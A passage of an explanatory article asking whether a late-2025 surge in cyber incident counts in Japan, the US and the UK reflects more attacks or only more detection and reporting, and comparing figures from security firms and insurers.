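Recorded Future's third quarter ran from July to September, so timing cannot explain the Japanese increase. If incidents among US adults had risen by 48%, a share of 10% would have become about 14%, which the polls would usually have detected. But the Japanese figures cover organisations, and criminals had particular reasons to look for personal data in Japan. A poll of Japanese adults in June and September would have been a fairer comparison, especially after the EPARK breach.

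### More attacks or more reports

Counts can also rise because organisations notice or report more attacks. In Japan, a new law on cyber defence required certain reports from 1 October. Recorded Future suggests that companies preparing for it may have disclosed incidents they would once have kept quiet. That could have inflated the third-quarter count before the duty took effect. The law may also have encouraged companies to contact their insurers in October, though they usually need a cost to recover before they can claim.

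Better detection has a similar effect. Enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service rose by 52% in a year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The service alerted 8,500 organisations that attackers might have compromised their systems, and some of them would otherwise have found out later or not at all. Yet the NCSC supported fewer cases that year, so better detection evidently doesn't always raise the count of serious incidents, perhaps because an early alert lets an organisation stop an attack before it needs help.

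News coverage probably added to the October figures. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. On 29 October, hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. IT managers who read about either event had good reason to search their companies' records for signs of a break-in, and some of the intrusions they found would have been months old.

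Outages can also raise the counts, even when no attacker is involved. Senior US security officials told Congress they had found no evidence that cyberattacks caused the November outages, but anyone who asked a security company for help at the time would have added to its count of requests.

Still, increased reporting is unlikely to account for most of the October surge. One US company that contacted Sygnia agreed to pay a ransom, but the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return later. That is one anecdote, but it describes a real extortion by a group with more victims than it could handle. Tokio Marine and Sompo also saw roughly similar jumps, and their clients had contracts and potential losses at stake. Extra caution might explain a rise of 20% or 30% in one month, but it is unlikely to explain a tripling at one insurer and a rise to 2.5 times the average at another.

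Rapid7's data are more ambiguous. Its total rose by 41%, but the number of severe incidents stayed level. Better detection could explain this, if companies are now finding minor break-ins they used to overlook. Automated tools that search for weak passwords could also explain it, since they make simple attacks easier but don't help with the hardest ones. Both possibilities are fairly reassuring for individuals, because a minor intrusion at a company is less likely than a severe one to expose millions of customers.

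### Figures that remain at odds

Most of these counts can be consistent with a flat poll, since they cover different months, countries or victims. The disagreement among the security companies is harder to explain. Comparing October with the year before, Sophos and Huntress reported flat incident counts, while Kroll reported a 72% rise and Sygnia reported that its count had tripled. The companies' different clients may account for this. A company that takes emergency calls from strangers will see a surge that a company monitoring a fixed set of customers might not, particularly if those customers are well protected.

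The companies also disagree about the role of AI. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, said AI could account for "a significant number" of Marsh's clients' incidents. She based this on signs that attackers were using AI tools to find weaknesses, which is weaker evidence than proof from individual investigations. She also attributed the recent increase partly to organisations taking longer to contain attacks and respond to incidents. Beek was wary of the idea that attackers with AI were overwhelming defenders, and pointed to his flat count of severe cases.
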